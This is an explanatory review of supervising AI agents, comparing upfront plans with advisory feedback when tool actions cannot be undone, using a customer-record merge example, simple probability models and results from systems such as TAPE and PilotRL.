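# Plans or Advice: Supervising AI Agents When Early Mistakes Cannot Be Undone

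## What is the difference between giving an agent a plan and giving it advice?

An AI agent is a language model with access to tools. It can search a database, edit files, send messages or book flights, and it keeps acting until it finishes the task or something stops it. A task may take dozens of steps, and an early mistake can spoil everything after it. The people who deploy agents therefore often add a supervisor, a person or a second model that guides the agent but takes no actions itself.

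Some supervisors give the agent an explicit plan before it acts and tell it to replan when the plan no longer fits the situation. Others let the agent start working, then comment on what it has done. It seems plausible that a plan is safer, especially when the agent's actions have lasting effects, since commenting on a deleted file cannot restore it. This hypothesis is harder to test than it looks because researchers use the words "plan" and "advice" loosely, and some of what they call advice is closer to a plan.

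### How an agent works

A language model by itself only produces text. To turn it into an agent, a developer puts it inside a program that runs a loop. The model reads the task, writes its reasoning about what to do, and then writes a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format for an action such as searching a table or deleting a row. The program runs the tool and adds the result, called the observation, to the end of the text. The model then reads the whole text again and writes its next piece of reasoning. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) credits ReAct, an agent method from 2023, with establishing this cycle of thought, action and observation. The full sequence of actions and observations is called the agent's trajectory.

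Suppose a company tells an agent to merge duplicate customer records. One customer, Anna Weber, has an old record with 37 orders and an unpaid invoice, and a new one from last month with only her current address. At step 1 of 10, the agent searches for her name and finds both. At step 2, it reasons that the newer record must be the right one and deletes the old one. Over the next eight steps, it looks for orders to carry over and finds none, cancels the invoice because it no longer belongs to anyone, emails Anna to confirm that her account is in order, and reports success. The damage happens at step 2, and every later step makes sense given what the agent can see by then.

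Zhai and colleagues distinguish an agent's context, which is everything it has read and written so far, from the state of the world outside. A developer can always cut the context back to an earlier point because it is only text, but often cannot return the world to an earlier state. Whatever a supervisor writes, whether a plan or a comment, goes into the context, so it can change what the agent does next but cannot undo what the agent has already done.

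### Plans, replanning signals and comments

Plan-first supervision gives the agent an explicit plan before its first action and replanning signals during execution. For Anna's records, the plan might be to find both records, save a copy of each, decide which one to keep, copy the missing details into it, move the orders and invoices, check the result, and only then delete the other record. A replanning signal is a message that the plan no longer fits the situation and must change.

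*AdaPlanner* (Sun, Zhuang and colleagues, 2023) is an early system of this kind. Its planner splits a task into subgoals and attaches to each one a condition that should hold afterwards. In one household task, the agent has to put clean lettuce on a dining table. The simulator only lets it clean the lettuce at a sink, but the plan leaves out the walk there, so the condition fails. The program then sends the model a report of where the agent is, what it is holding and what it last tried. The model adds the walk to the plan, and the agent resumes from step 3 instead of starting over. Sun and colleagues count this as replanning because the plan itself changes, unlike a weaker kind of adjustment in which the agent changes only its next action in response to an observation.

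The signal to replan can come from different sources. *TAPE* (Jeong, Kim and Lee, 2026) compares the predicted state with the state the agent reached, and replans whenever the two differ. In *Plover* (2026), a system for steering agents that operate graphical interfaces, either the user or the software can trigger replanning.

Advisory feedback is a comment on the steps an agent has already taken, and the agent may follow or ignore it. *Ask Your Advisor* (Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues, 2026) pairs a cheap model, the executor, with a stronger one, the advisor. The advisor reads the task and the whole trajectory so far, then writes an assessment with recommended next steps. It cannot run tools or submit the final answer. The executor keeps control throughout and can adapt or disregard the recommendations.

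Many systems combine all of these. In *GameBoyWorlds* (Ashok, Shen and colleagues, 2026), an executor agent plays old video games under a supervisor that first divides the task into subgoals. When the executor fails at a subgoal, the supervisor diagnoses the failure and sends it back with a hint. If several hints don't help, the supervisor considers whether the subgoals are at fault and, if so, writes new ones. Both roles run on the same model, so a supervisor need not be more capable than the agent it supervises. We can tell little about which parts of the system helped from its overall success rate.

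### Timing, scope and binding force

The usual contrast between plans and advice mixes three properties that can easily vary independently. Timing is whether the guidance arrives before or after the action it concerns. Scope is how much it covers, from the next step to the whole task. Binding force is how strictly the agent must follow it. People tend to think of a plan as early, broad and compulsory, and of advice as late, narrow and optional.

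Unless the system enforces it, a plan in an agent's prompt has about the binding force of firm advice, because the agent may not carry it out. Jeong and colleagues model such an agent as following the plan with some probability between 0 and 1 while the situation matches it, and as falling back on step-by-step reasoning otherwise. Their own system pushes that probability towards 1 through constrained decoding, which restricts the model's output so that it can generate only the planned tool call. Most systems do not do this. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) examines cases in which an agent declares one plan and then deviates from it. *From Plan to Action* (Hirzel and Jabbarvand, 2026) examines 21,120 trajectories of programming agents and finds that periodic reminders of the plan can reduce violations, so the agents were evidently able to deviate from it.

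Advice on the next step is hard to classify for a different reason. The advisor of Sowietzki and colleagues can comment at three points: before the executor's next instruction, when progress stalls, and just before the agent delivers its result. The comment before an instruction is about what has already happened, but it arrives in time to shape the agent's next action. At a stall, the system inserts the comment before replanning, where it works much like a replanning signal. Only the comment before delivery looks like feedback in the ordinary sense, and even then the agent gets one more round of revision if the advisor finds the work off track.

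Some "advice" hardly fits the definition. In *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* (2026), a trained advisor writes guidance tailored to each task, and the executor reads it on every call. This guidance is early and broad, like a plan, though it need not list steps. At the other extreme, pre-execution checks review one proposed action before it takes effect. In *Agents on a LEASH* (Michelson, Bibal and Minton, 2026), for example, a web agent confirms that a page contains a username box before it types a username.

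| Guidance | Timing | Scope | Binding force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan in the prompt, as Jeong and colleagues model it | Before the first action | Whole task | Optional in practice |
| Plan with constrained decoding, Jeong and colleagues | Before the first action, renewed after a mismatch | Whole task | Enforced |
| Tailored guidance, *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* | In view at every call | Whole task | Optional |
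| Comment before an instruction, Sowietzki and colleagues | After earlier actions, before the next | Mostly the next steps | Optional |
| Comment before delivery, Sowietzki and colleagues | After nearly all the work | The result | Optional, with one more revision |
| Hint after a failure, Ashok and colleagues | After an attempt | One subgoal | Optional |
| Check before an action, Michelson and colleagues | Before each action | One action | Enforced |

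An experiment that compares a plan with advice will usually vary at least two of these columns at once. If the plan works better, that could be because it came early, covered the whole task, or left the agent less room to ignore it. A test of timing alone would give the agent the same content, with the same force, at different moments.

Timing is also relative, since a comment on step 4 arrives before step 5. For Anna's records, it hardly matters whether the guidance is called a plan or advice, as long as it reaches the agent before step 2. That step matters more than the others because of what the agent's actions do to the database.

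### What an action leaves behind

In a stateful environment, an action changes what later actions will find. The customer database is stateful because a search at step 3 returns something different after the deletion at step 2. An encyclopedia used only for looking up facts is barely stateful, if at all. *What Structurally Breaks an Agent?* (Anand, Wang and Du, 2026) uses a simplified example in which the agent must complete eight operations, each of which changes a stored number that later operations may depend on. The agent has to know the current numbers to choose correctly at any point, and a single invalid choice ends the run with no retry.

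An action is viable if the agent can still reach the goal after taking it. Jeong and colleagues put this formally. In state s, an action a is viable if, for some number of steps K ≥ 1,

Pr(goal reached after K steps | s, a) > 0.

A dead end is a state from which the agent can no longer reach the goal, whatever it does. If the agent still has any chance above zero of reaching the goal, the state is not a dead end.

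Dead ends differ from irreversible actions. Deleting the correct duplicate at the end of the merge may be irreversible, but it is what the company wants. A mistake that could be undone may still be fatal if the agent lacks the steps or money to undo it, which is why Jeong and colleagues count an exhausted budget as a dead end. If repairing Anna's record takes four extra steps and the agent has only two to spare, the run fails even though the database would have allowed the repair.

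Effects on the world come in roughly three grades:

- **Reversible:** the agent can restore the earlier state exactly, for instance by changing a phone number back.
- **Compensable:** the agent can do something that makes up for the effect without erasing it. A refund after a charge returns the money, but the charge still appears on the statement and the fee may be gone.
- **Irreversible:** no later action open to the agent can remove the effect, as when it sends an email or deletes the only backup.

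*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three requirements for exact restoration. Somebody must have recorded the earlier state in full. The agent must already have the authority to write it back without another person's help. No outsider can have seen or acted on the changed state in the meantime. The paper also adds a grade that the simpler scheme lacks, "hard to recover", for effects that only a person or some outside process can repair. If Anna's record survives in a backup that only an administrator can open, the company can still recover it even though the agent cannot.

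Researchers sometimes disagree about how to classify an action. Zhai and colleagues class a sent email as compensable, because the agent can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi treat delivering content to outsiders as irreversible, because deleting a message does not make its recipients forget it. The stricter view seems right to me as a matter of definition, since a correction adds a second email without undoing the first.

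*POLAR* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It scores tool calls by how far the agent can undo them, giving partial credit to actions that can be compensated for and zero to external side effects.

Irreversible tools are common. Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools that developers offer to agents through MCP, a standard for connecting models to software. Of the 203 that change anything, they labelled 115 irreversible, 39 hard to recover, 18 compensable and 31 exactly restorable. These labels are drafts and not very reliable. When Sufi reviewed a sample with AI assistance, 75 of 148 ratings matched the draft, though 67 of the 73 that differed were more severe.

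### The wrong record at step 2

With a good plan in its context, Anna's agent has no reason to delete anything at step 2, because the plan puts the deletion last, after the agent has saved copies and moved the orders. This works only if the plan is right and the agent follows it. If the supervisor writes "keep the most recent record" in the plan, an agent that follows it will make the same mistake with the supervisor's approval.

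A replanning signal could help at two points. Suppose the supervisor wrote that bad plan, assuming the old record was empty. The search at step 1 finds 37 orders, so the assumption is false. If the agent gets a signal saying so then, it can stop before the record is lost. If the signal comes only after step 2, when the agent looks for orders and finds none, the record is already gone. The agent can still abandon the remaining steps, which leaves the invoice intact and prevents the misleading email.

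Now suppose that the agent has no plan, and an advisor remarks after step 5 that the deleted record was the one with the order history. How much the remark helps depends almost entirely on whether the data can be recovered. If deleted records sit in a recycle bin for 30 days, the agent restores the old one, copies the address across and loses a few steps. If there is no recycle bin but the shipping system has its own list of orders, the agent can rebuild most of the history, with some detail lost. If the deletion was permanent and no copy exists, advice can only limit the damage, for example by getting the agent to tell a person before it emails the customer. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) makes the general point that an early irreversible action limits which corrections are possible later.

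The same remark after step 1 would have prevented the deletion as well as any plan could.

### The test environments

Most of the evidence comes from a few simulated environments, which differ a good deal in the consequences of mistakes. Experimenters can start a new run in any of them, but the important difference for the agent is whether it can recover from a mistake within its current run.

Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares, has the clearest dead ends of the environments discussed here. The player cannot pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and if the corner is not a target, the puzzle is lost. *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners* (2026) calls such positions trap states. *PACE* (2026) contrasts Sokoban with the sliding-tile puzzle, where the player can always slide a tile back.

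ALFWorld is a simulated household that the agent explores through text, with tasks like the one about the lettuce. It is forgiving because an agent that walks to the wrong cupboard can walk to another. Jeong and colleagues made it less forgiving by adding limits on actions and budgets. In their version, agents get stuck largely because they use up their allowance, rather than because they destroy something the task needs.

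AppWorld simulates nine everyday apps, including Gmail, Venmo and Amazon, which the agent operates by writing code. According to *ProST* (2025), it has 750 tasks, and a program grades each run by checking the final state of the database against handwritten conditions. Whether an error can be undone probably depends on the app. An agent can delete a stray note, but it may be unable to recover a payment sent to the wrong person.

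*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on customer service. The agent talks to a customer played by a language model and changes orders or flight bookings in a database. It passes only if the final database matches the one correct outcome and its replies contain the required information. In the retail tasks, the agent can return or exchange items from a delivered order only once, so some mistakes can't be undone. One simulated customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items, but if only one is possible, prefers whichever saves more money. The return saves more, so an agent that processes the exchange first can no longer reach the correct outcome. However, as Yao and colleagues acknowledge, an agent can pass even after issuing a return that the customer never confirmed. A successor, τ²-bench, adds telecom tasks in which the customer can use tools too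 (*MUA-RL*, 2025), so the agent is no longer the only one making changes.

SWE-bench takes its tasks from real bug reports in open-source software. The agent edits the code, and tests then determine whether the edit fixes the problem. SWE-bench Verified is a subset that people have screened for quality. An agent that makes a bad edit can normally rewrite the lines or recover the old file from version control, so dead ends should be rare unless it runs out of time or money. A late comment therefore has a fair chance of being useful, much better than in Sokoban once the box is in the corner.

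## Why would a plan matter more when mistakes cannot be undone?

The case for plans rests on the difference between mistakes an agent can repair and those it cannot. A few lines of arithmetic can state the argument and show where it is weak.

### Preventing errors and repairing them

Suppose that a task takes T steps, that the agent gets each step wrong with probability e, and that a single unrepaired error ruins the task. The agent then succeeds with probability

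(1 − e)^T.

An agent with a 5% error rate at each step has a 36% chance of getting all 20 steps of a task right, even though it averages 19 correct steps. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026), a study of inspection in factories and in AI reasoning, describes a process with 100 steps and 99% accuracy at each one. That process averages 99 correct steps but gets all 100 right only about 37% of the time.

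A supervisor can improve on this by repairing errors or by preventing them. Advice about steps already taken repairs them, but only if they are reversible. If a share s of errors are reversible and advice repairs a share q of those, then a share sq of all errors disappears, and the agent succeeds with probability

(1 − e(1 − sq))^T.

A plan prevents errors. It lowers the error rate from e to e′, but the plan itself is wrong with probability w, and in that case the run fails. The agent succeeds with probability

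(1 − w)(1 − e′)^T.

This last formula does not include the share s, because an error that the plan prevents never has to be undone. So as s falls, advice becomes less useful, but the plan remains just as useful.

To get a sense of the sizes, let the plan cut the error rate from 5% to 3% and be wrong one time in 20, and let advice repair 60% of reversible errors. Over 20 steps, the agent's chances of success are:

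| Share of errors that are reversible | No help | Advice only | Plan only | Plan and advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 36% | 67% | 52% | 75% |
| 75% | 36% | 57% | 52% | 68% |
| 50% | 36% | 49% | 52% | 62% |
| 25% | 36% | 42% | 52% | 57% |
| 0% | 36% | 36% | 52% | 52% |

Advice does 15 percentage points better than the plan when every error is reversible and 16 points worse when no error is. The two do equally well when s is about 0.58. The last column is based on the assumption that advice works just as well on an agent that already has a plan. If that is true, a supervisor has little reason to choose between them.

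These inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. Advice becomes less useful as s falls whatever the inputs, but the crossover depends heavily on them. If advice repaired only 30% of reversible errors, an agent with advice would succeed at most 49% of the time, and the plan would do better at every value of s. If more than about 34% of plans were wrong, the agent would do better with no plan at all. The crossover also rises with task length, from about s = 0.34 for 5 steps to 0.65 for 100, because the agent risks a bad plan only once but benefits from a good one at every step.

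### Where the arithmetic is too simple

The formulas treat errors as independent, but in practice some tasks are much harder than others. Suppose the agent never errs on half of its tasks and has a 10% error rate on the other half. The average is still 5%, but the agent succeeds unaided 56% of the time because its errors are concentrated in runs that one error would have ruined anyway. If plans and advice cut errors in the same proportions as before, the agent succeeds 61% of the time with a plan and, when every error is reversible, 72% with advice. The crossover drops to about 0.47. The plan looks worse here because a wrong plan ruins easy tasks that the agent would have finished alone.

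Assuming that a wrong plan always fails is also harsh, because the agent might notice the problem and carry on without the plan. If a wrong plan left the agent with its unaided error rate of 5%, the crossover would rise from 0.58 to 0.64. But the agent would have to notice the problem before doing something irreversible.

I least trust the assumption that the plan's benefit does not depend on s. Plan-first supervision includes replanning signals, which can lead the agent to repair reversible errors much as comments do. If the signals led it to repair 30% of such errors, plan-first supervision would reach 62% when every error is reversible, and advice would do better only when s was above about 0.83.

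A plan's value also depends on which errors it prevents. Suppose half of the errors in a task are reversible, and the agent has both a plan and advice. If the plan lowers the total error rate from 5% to 3% by preventing only irreversible errors, the agent succeeds in 70% of runs. If the plan achieves the same reduction by preventing only reversible errors, the agent succeeds in 55%, because advice would have caught many of those errors anyway. A plan that mostly prevents reversible errors therefore adds little, especially in tasks where mistakes cannot be undone.

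Relying on advice also involves an unstated assumption that advice repairs early errors as easily as late ones. Emadi shows why that may be false. If someone judges a process of H steps only by whether the final result was right, the information that result gives about step t shrinks in proportion to η^(H − t), where η is a number below 1 that measures how far each later step blurs the difference between good and bad earlier work. With η at 0.85, about 20% of the information remains after 10 steps and 4% after 20. This limit applies to an advisor who waits for the result and then asks what went wrong, but not to one who can judge each step directly. The decay starts over at each intermediate check, and Emadi proves that spacing the checks evenly is the safest choice when every step blurs the information equally.

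### Planning errors and sampling errors

The arithmetic rests on the assumption that a plan lowers the error rate. To explain how it might do so, Jeong and colleagues split the agent's choice at each step into two parts. The agent first reasons about what to do and settles on a planned action, then generates the tool call to carry it out. A planning error occurs when the planned action is not viable. A sampling error occurs when the agent does something other than what it planned, for instance because language models choose their words partly at random. Anna's agent makes a planning error if it decides to delete the old record. It makes a sampling error if it correctly decides to keep the old record but then types that record's number into the delete command.

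Call the probabilities of these errors ε_p and ε_s. A sampling error does not always do harm. Let δ_b be the probability that departing from a viable planned action leads to a non-viable one, and δ_r the probability that departing from a non-viable planned action happens to lead to a viable one. The agent can then take a viable action in two ways: it plans well and any slip is harmless, or it plans badly and a slip rescues it. Adding the two gives the chance of a viable action at each step:

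v = (1 − ε_p)(1 − ε_s δ_b) + ε_p ε_s δ_r.

Jeong and colleagues prove that if a task needs at least T steps and errors are independent, an agent that reasons step by step succeeds with probability at most v^T. The bound is exact when the task ends at step T. This bound is (1 − e)^T with e split into its parts.

Now give the agent a complete plan that it wrote before acting. Let α be the probability that the situation at a given step matches the plan, and p_follow the probability that the agent then follows it. Whenever both happen, the agent copies the next action from the plan and makes no sampling error. Otherwise it goes back to reasoning step by step. Its sampling error rate therefore falls to

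(1 − α p_follow) ε_s,

while its planning error rate stays at ε_p.

In a made-up example with ε_p at 3%, ε_s at 4%, δ_b at 0.5 and δ_r at 0.1, the step-by-step agent succeeds in about 36% of 20-step tasks. If the situation matches the plan 90% of the time and the agent follows the plan in 90% of those cases, success rises to 50%. If the situation always matched the plan and the agent always followed it, success would rise to at most 54% (0.97^20), because 3% of the planned actions are still fatal.

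This comparison favours the plan only if slips do at least as much harm as good overall ((1 − ε_p)δ_b ≥ ε_p δ_r). Jeong and colleagues consider this condition reasonable, and it is hard to disagree unless the agent plans so badly that slips improve its results overall.

Planning in advance does not reduce planning errors in this model because the agent writes its own plan, using the same reasoning it would have used along the way, so each planned step is as likely to be wrong as before. This is an assumption, not something the proof establishes, but it roughly fits what Jeong and colleagues measured in Sokoban, where a program can work out the right moves. Planning in advance cut sampling errors from 8.3% to 4.7% and planning errors only from 50.7% to 47.7%. If errors were independent, an agent that plans a fatal move almost half the time could solve 17% of the puzzles, as this one did, only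 if a puzzle took about three moves. Sokoban puzzles normally take many more, so the errors must cluster.

A supervisor who knows the customer database better than the agent may well write a plan with fewer planning errors, and the propositions don't rule this out. But the plan can also contain more errors. In the formal model, a planner predicts whether each tool call will succeed, but not what it will return. For Anna's records, the planner can foresee that the search will work, but not that it will find 37 orders. An agent that reasons after the search has this information, which a planner writing everything beforehand has to guess.

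Assuming that α is the same at every step also favors the plan. One departure can leave the agent in a situation the plan doesn't cover, and no later step will match the plan until someone writes a new one. The benefit of an unrevised plan should therefore fade on long tasks.

Jeong and colleagues also try to reduce planning errors by having the agent write several plans and using a separate program to choose among the actions they propose. If each of d candidates at a step independently has probability ε_p of being non-viable, all of them are non-viable with probability (ε_p)^d. Two candidates at every step would cut a 3% error rate to 0.09% and raise the chance of success over 20 steps from 54% to 98%. These figures assume that the program always recognises a viable action and that the candidates fail independently. Independence is implausible when one model writes all the plans, because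 it may repeat the same misunderstanding in each. In Sokoban, the full method only reduced planning errors to 36.7%.

### What one mistake costs

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) reached a closely related result in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. They studied programs that learn by copying an expert, such as one that learns to steer a car in a racing game. If the program trains only on the expert's own driving, it sees only the situations that a good driver gets into. After its first mistake, it is in an unfamiliar situation, where it is likely to make another.

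Suppose that each step costs between 0 and 1, and that the learner departs from the expert with probability ε in the situations the expert would reach. Over T steps, the learner's total cost can then exceed the expert's by as much as

T²ε.

The square comes from errors leading to further errors, and in some problems the extra loss does grow this fast.

The remedy that Ross and colleagues propose is interactive. The learner drives, the expert says what it would have done in each situation the learner reached, and the learner trains on those answers before driving again. The guarantee then improves to roughly

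uTε,

where ε is now the error rate in the situations the learner itself reaches. The number u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. To prove the basic bound, they let the learner control one more step at a time before handing over to the expert. Each additional step costs at most u, and only when learner and expert disagree, which happens with probability ε on average. There are T such steps.

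The benefit of interactive correction depends on u. If the expert can get back on course within a few steps, u is a small constant and correction helps a great deal. If one mistake can spoil the whole run, u may be as large as T, and uTε becomes T²ε again. With 20 steps and an error rate of 5%, a u of 2 limits the extra cost to 2 units out of a possible 20. A u of 20 raises that limit to the full 20, so it guarantees nothing.

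This result is about training, where the expert's corrections improve the learner's next attempt, while a supervisor's comment is supposed to rescue the current one. But u matters in both cases because it measures how much harm a mistake does even with the best possible help afterwards. For Anna's deleted record, that harm ranges from a few extra steps to the loss of the entire task. The result concerns the worst case, and it supports the claim that help after a mistake is less useful the harder the mistake is to recover from, which leaves the supervisor with the job of making mistakes rarer. It does not show that plans are better.

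### Replanning after the fall

A plan does not protect an agent from a dead end that the plan overlooks. Researchers in automated planning learned this from FF-Replan, the program that won the first international competition for planning under uncertainty in 2004. FF-Replan assumes that every action will have its most likely outcome and finds the shortest route to the goal on that basis. It follows that route until something unexpected happens, then plans again from the state it has reached.

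Little and Thiebaux (2007), in *Probabilistic planning vs replanning*, asked when this approach does worse than planning that accounts for probabilities. *Probabilistically interesting planning problems* (2018), an informal summary of their work, gives the example of a climber stuck on a roof after the ladder has fallen. The climber can call for help, in which case someone will certainly put the ladder back, or try to get down alone, with a 40% chance of a fatal fall. FF-Replan considers only the likelier outcome of the climb, so it treats climbing down as safe and quick, and chooses it. If the climber falls, replanning cannot help.

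Replanning falls short in this way only when there is more than one route to the goal, the agent's choices affect which one it takes, and there is a dead end the agent can make less likely without giving up on the goal. The roof example meets all of these conditions. A block-stacking puzzle, also in the 2004 competition, does not, because the worst that can happen is that a block drops and the agent has to pick it up again. Replanning works well there for much the same reason that late advice works well on reversible errors.

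A replanner can sometimes choose better if it takes probabilities into account. One variant gives every outcome a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of its probability, so the route with the lowest total penalty is the one most likely to go exactly as planned. Calling for help is certain to work and has a penalty of zero, while climbing down safely has a penalty of about 0.51, so this variant calls for help. *Probabilistically interesting planning problems* notes that this method is still suboptimal on many other problems. One weakness is that it judges each route by a single chain of events, although a good action may leave several ways to succeed.

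This is awkward for plan-first supervision. A supervisor who writes a plan assuming all will go well, and signals a replan only after something has failed, is doing what FF-Replan does. The signal comes as late as any comment would, but in the roof example somebody needs to consider the fall before the agent starts to climb.

Breaking the task into subgoals does not solve this either. *Landmark-Assisted Monte Carlo Planning* (2025) tests a planner that combines subgoals with a search over possible futures, including on problems with dead ends. In one, a car has a 40% chance of a flat tyre at every move, and only some locations have spares. The planner did significantly better than the same kind of search without subgoals on 11 of 29 such problems. But it can fail quickly if it greedily pursues a badly placed subgoal. For example, a subgoal might lead the car down a short road with no spares.

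### The case for waiting

An argument from economics seems to reverse the case for plans. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considers whether to develop a piece of wilderness when nobody yet knows what it is worth and nobody can restore it later. It finds that if people can expect to learn more, leaving the land alone has an additional value that a simple comparison of expected benefits misses. This is the quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It requires uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn.

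Suppose that developing a valley today is worth 10 million, while preserving it permanently is equally likely to be worth 0 or 18 million, an average of 9 million. An owner who must make a final decision today will develop it. But suppose the owner could wait a year and learn what preservation is worth, though development would then be worth only 7 million. The owner would develop if preservation turned out to be worth 0 and preserve if it turned out to be worth 18 million. That averages 12.5 million, so waiting is better than developing today.

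Economists measure this advantage in more than one way. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, examined how quasi-option value relates to the option value that Dixit and Pindyck had identified in business investment. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, worked out the exact relation. Quasi-option value is the value of learning if the owner preserves the land for now. In the valley example it is 3.5 million, because an owner who waited and learned would get 12.5 million, while one who waited but learned nothing would get 9 million. The Dixit–Pindyck value is the net gain from keeping the choice open rather than developing at once, which here is 2.5 million.

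Applied to agents, this argument is the most serious objection to plan-first supervision. A supervisor who writes a plan before the agent's first action decides when they know the least. If irreversibility makes it valuable to wait and learn, then plans should work worst in the cases where the hypothesis predicts they will work best. The supervisor who wrote "keep the most recent record" before anyone had looked at Anna's records made the mistake of deciding too early.

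The objection is right about that supervisor, but it treats two kinds of commitment as one. The owner of the valley commits by building on it, whereas a supervisor who writes a plan can still easily rewrite it. The argument is a reason against taking the irreversible action early, and an agent with no plan may do that too, as Anna's did.

A plan can also have the agent gather information before it acts. *POrTAL* (2025), a planning method for robots, uses the example of a robot looking for a cup that is probably on a desk but may be on the kitchen table. The planner FF-Replan generally sends the robot straight to the desk, and the robot has to come back if the cup is not there. It is better to check the kitchen table on the way, though here that only saves some walking. When the later step is deleting a record, checking first may prevent a mistaken deletion that cannot be undone.

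The strength of this reply depends on how much risk, time and money the look-ups involve. In the illustrative model, suppose that four extra look-ups reduce the chance of a wrong plan from 5% to 1%. If each one carried the usual 3% risk of a fatal error, the agent's chance of success would fall from 52% to 48%. If the look-ups are harmless, as reading a database generally is, it rises to 54%. There is still a case for acting early when look-ups would use up a tight budget or make the agent miss a deadline. The objection also still applies to plans that the agent cannot revise, because strict enforcement makes the agent act on a guess.

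Still, nobody can plan in detail for what a search has not yet found. Writing a branch for every possible finding quickly becomes impractical, since ten yes-or-no questions already allow 1,024 combinations. *Replanning in Domains with Partial Information and Sensing Actions* (Shani and Brafman) describes a method that takes less work. The planner solves a simplified version of the problem, follows the resulting plan while that is safe, and replans when it no longer is. For Anna's agent, that would mean revising the plan after the search and before deleting anything.

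## Do agents fail less often when they start from a plan?

Agents usually fail less often with a plan than without one. But the gain from a plain plan is often small, and a poor plan can be worse than none. Few of the experiments involve actions the agent cannot undo, so the evidence that plans help at all is stronger than the evidence that they help most when mistakes are permanent.

### A puzzle in which one push can be fatal

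Sokoban is the main exception, because a single push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Jeong and colleagues tested an agent running on GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025, on ten puzzles with six-move solutions. It had ten attempts at each puzzle and a limit of eight moves per attempt. The agent succeeded in 5% of attempts when it worked step by step, and in 17% when it first wrote out a full list of moves and kept that list in its prompt. With TAPE, the system that Jeong and colleagues built, it succeeded in 46%.

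TAPE first has the model write several complete plans, four in this experiment, and predict the position after every move. It then merges identical positions, which combines the plans into a graph with positions as nodes and moves as links. If two plans pass through the same position, the agent can start on one and finish on the other, so the graph may contain a solution that none of the four plans contained.

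The model next gives each position a score: 1 if the puzzle is solved, −1 if it sees no way to win from there, and 0 otherwise. A solver, which is an ordinary optimisation program and not a language model, picks the best route through the graph. Let x(e, l) be 1 if the route uses move e at step l and 0 if it does not, and let r(e) be the score of the position that move e leads to. The solver maximises

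Σ_l Σ_e r(e) · x(e, l).

The route must take exactly one move per step, start each move where the last one ended, and finish at one of the graph's end positions. If actions use up time or money, the total the route is predicted to use must also fit within the remaining budget.

TAPE then uses constrained decoding to force the model to output the chosen move. If the resulting position differs from the predicted one, TAPE discards the graph and starts again from the actual position. Otherwise the agent takes the next move on the route.

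| Method | Planned moves that were not viable | Moves that differed from the planned move | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step | 50.7% | 8.3% | 5% |
| Plain plan | 47.7% | 4.7% | 17% |
| TAPE | 36.7% | 0% | 46% |

The plain plan mainly reduced slips. TAPE eliminated them and also somewhat improved the agent's choice of moves. More than a third of its planned moves were still not viable, because the solver searches a graph that the language model built. If the model mispredicts where a push will leave a box, following the best route in the graph may make the real puzzle unsolvable.

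The first column makes all three methods look worse than they are, because once an agent has lost a puzzle, every later move probably counts as another error. In one of Jeong and colleagues' examples, the step-by-step agent goes wrong at move 5 and keeps moving until move 8. The column therefore ranks the methods but doesn't give the chance of a first fatal mistake.

### How much of the gain comes from planning

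Jeong and colleagues removed each part of TAPE in turn to find out which ones matter. Success fell from 46% to 42% when the language model rather than the solver chose the route, to 38% without replanning, and to 36% when the agent could depart from the chosen move. Success was between 19% and 37% with only one of the three parts left, depending on the part, and 11% with none.

Each figure comes from 100 attempts and has a standard error of three to five points, so the experiment is too imprecise to show which part matters most. But the drop from 46% to 11% is much too large to be chance. The stripped-down version still wrote four plans but did no better than an agent with one plain plan, so writing more plans was evidently not enough. The agent also needed some combination of a good way to choose a plan, a guarantee that it would carry out that plan, and a way to revise it.

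Extra computation does not explain the result either. When the step-by-step agent also sampled four options at every step and took the best, it succeeded in 8% of attempts, and the agent with a plain plan succeeded in 22%. As the limit rose from 8 moves to 22, TAPE's success rate rose from 46% to 75%, while the other two agents hardly improved. That would be expected if they tended to block a box early, since extra moves cannot free it.

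The comparison may overstate TAPE's advantage, however. The step-by-step agent's prompt includes a rule that it must push a box whenever it can, which is bad advice in a game that players lose through careless pushes. The agent with a plain plan uses the same prompt when it moves. TAPE's planning prompt does not contain the rule, and its forced execution prevents the rule from affecting the move. The rule could account for some of the 29-point gap between TAPE and the plain plan.

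Jeong and colleagues also compared easy and hard versions of Sokoban puzzles, ALFWorld household tasks, arithmetic problems and factual research questions. The hard Sokoban puzzles needed ten moves instead of six, and the hard versions of the other tasks had tighter budgets, so the agent had less room to recover from a mistake. The plain plan's advantage barely grew on the hard versions, although it should have grown if plans matter more when mistakes are harder to repair. Success fell by 55% on average for the step-by-step agent and by 52% for the agent with a plain plan, which it wrote for itself and could ignore. Success fell by only 28% with TAPE, whose plan was checked, enforced and revisable.

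None of this tests a supervisor in the usual sense, because the same model wrote the plans and carried them out.

### Plans from a second model

*PilotRL* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a comparison that comes closer. The researchers tested three small open models in six simulated games and household environments. Each model ran step by step, then again with plans from MPO, a separate planner that supplies high-level guidance. A language model judged the runs, and the score averages whether the agent finished the task and how efficiently it did so.

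Starting from a plan raised the average score from 41.0 to 56.4 for Qwen2.5-7B, from 41.7 to 50.9 for LLaMA3.1-8B, and from 49.4 to 51.9 for Qwen3-8B. Scores improved in 16 of the 18 combinations of model and environment. The exceptions were LLaMA in a crafting game and Qwen3 in a maze, which each lost two or three points. Qwen3 scored highest without a plan and gained the least from one, perhaps because it already did some of the planning itself. The most capable models of late 2026 might gain even less, but results from three small models are weak evidence for that.

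The gains from plans do not clearly depend on whether the agent can undo its actions. Plans helped every model more than average in Wordle, where a guess cannot be taken back, but they also helped two of the three models more than average in ALFWorld, where mistakes are easier to undo.

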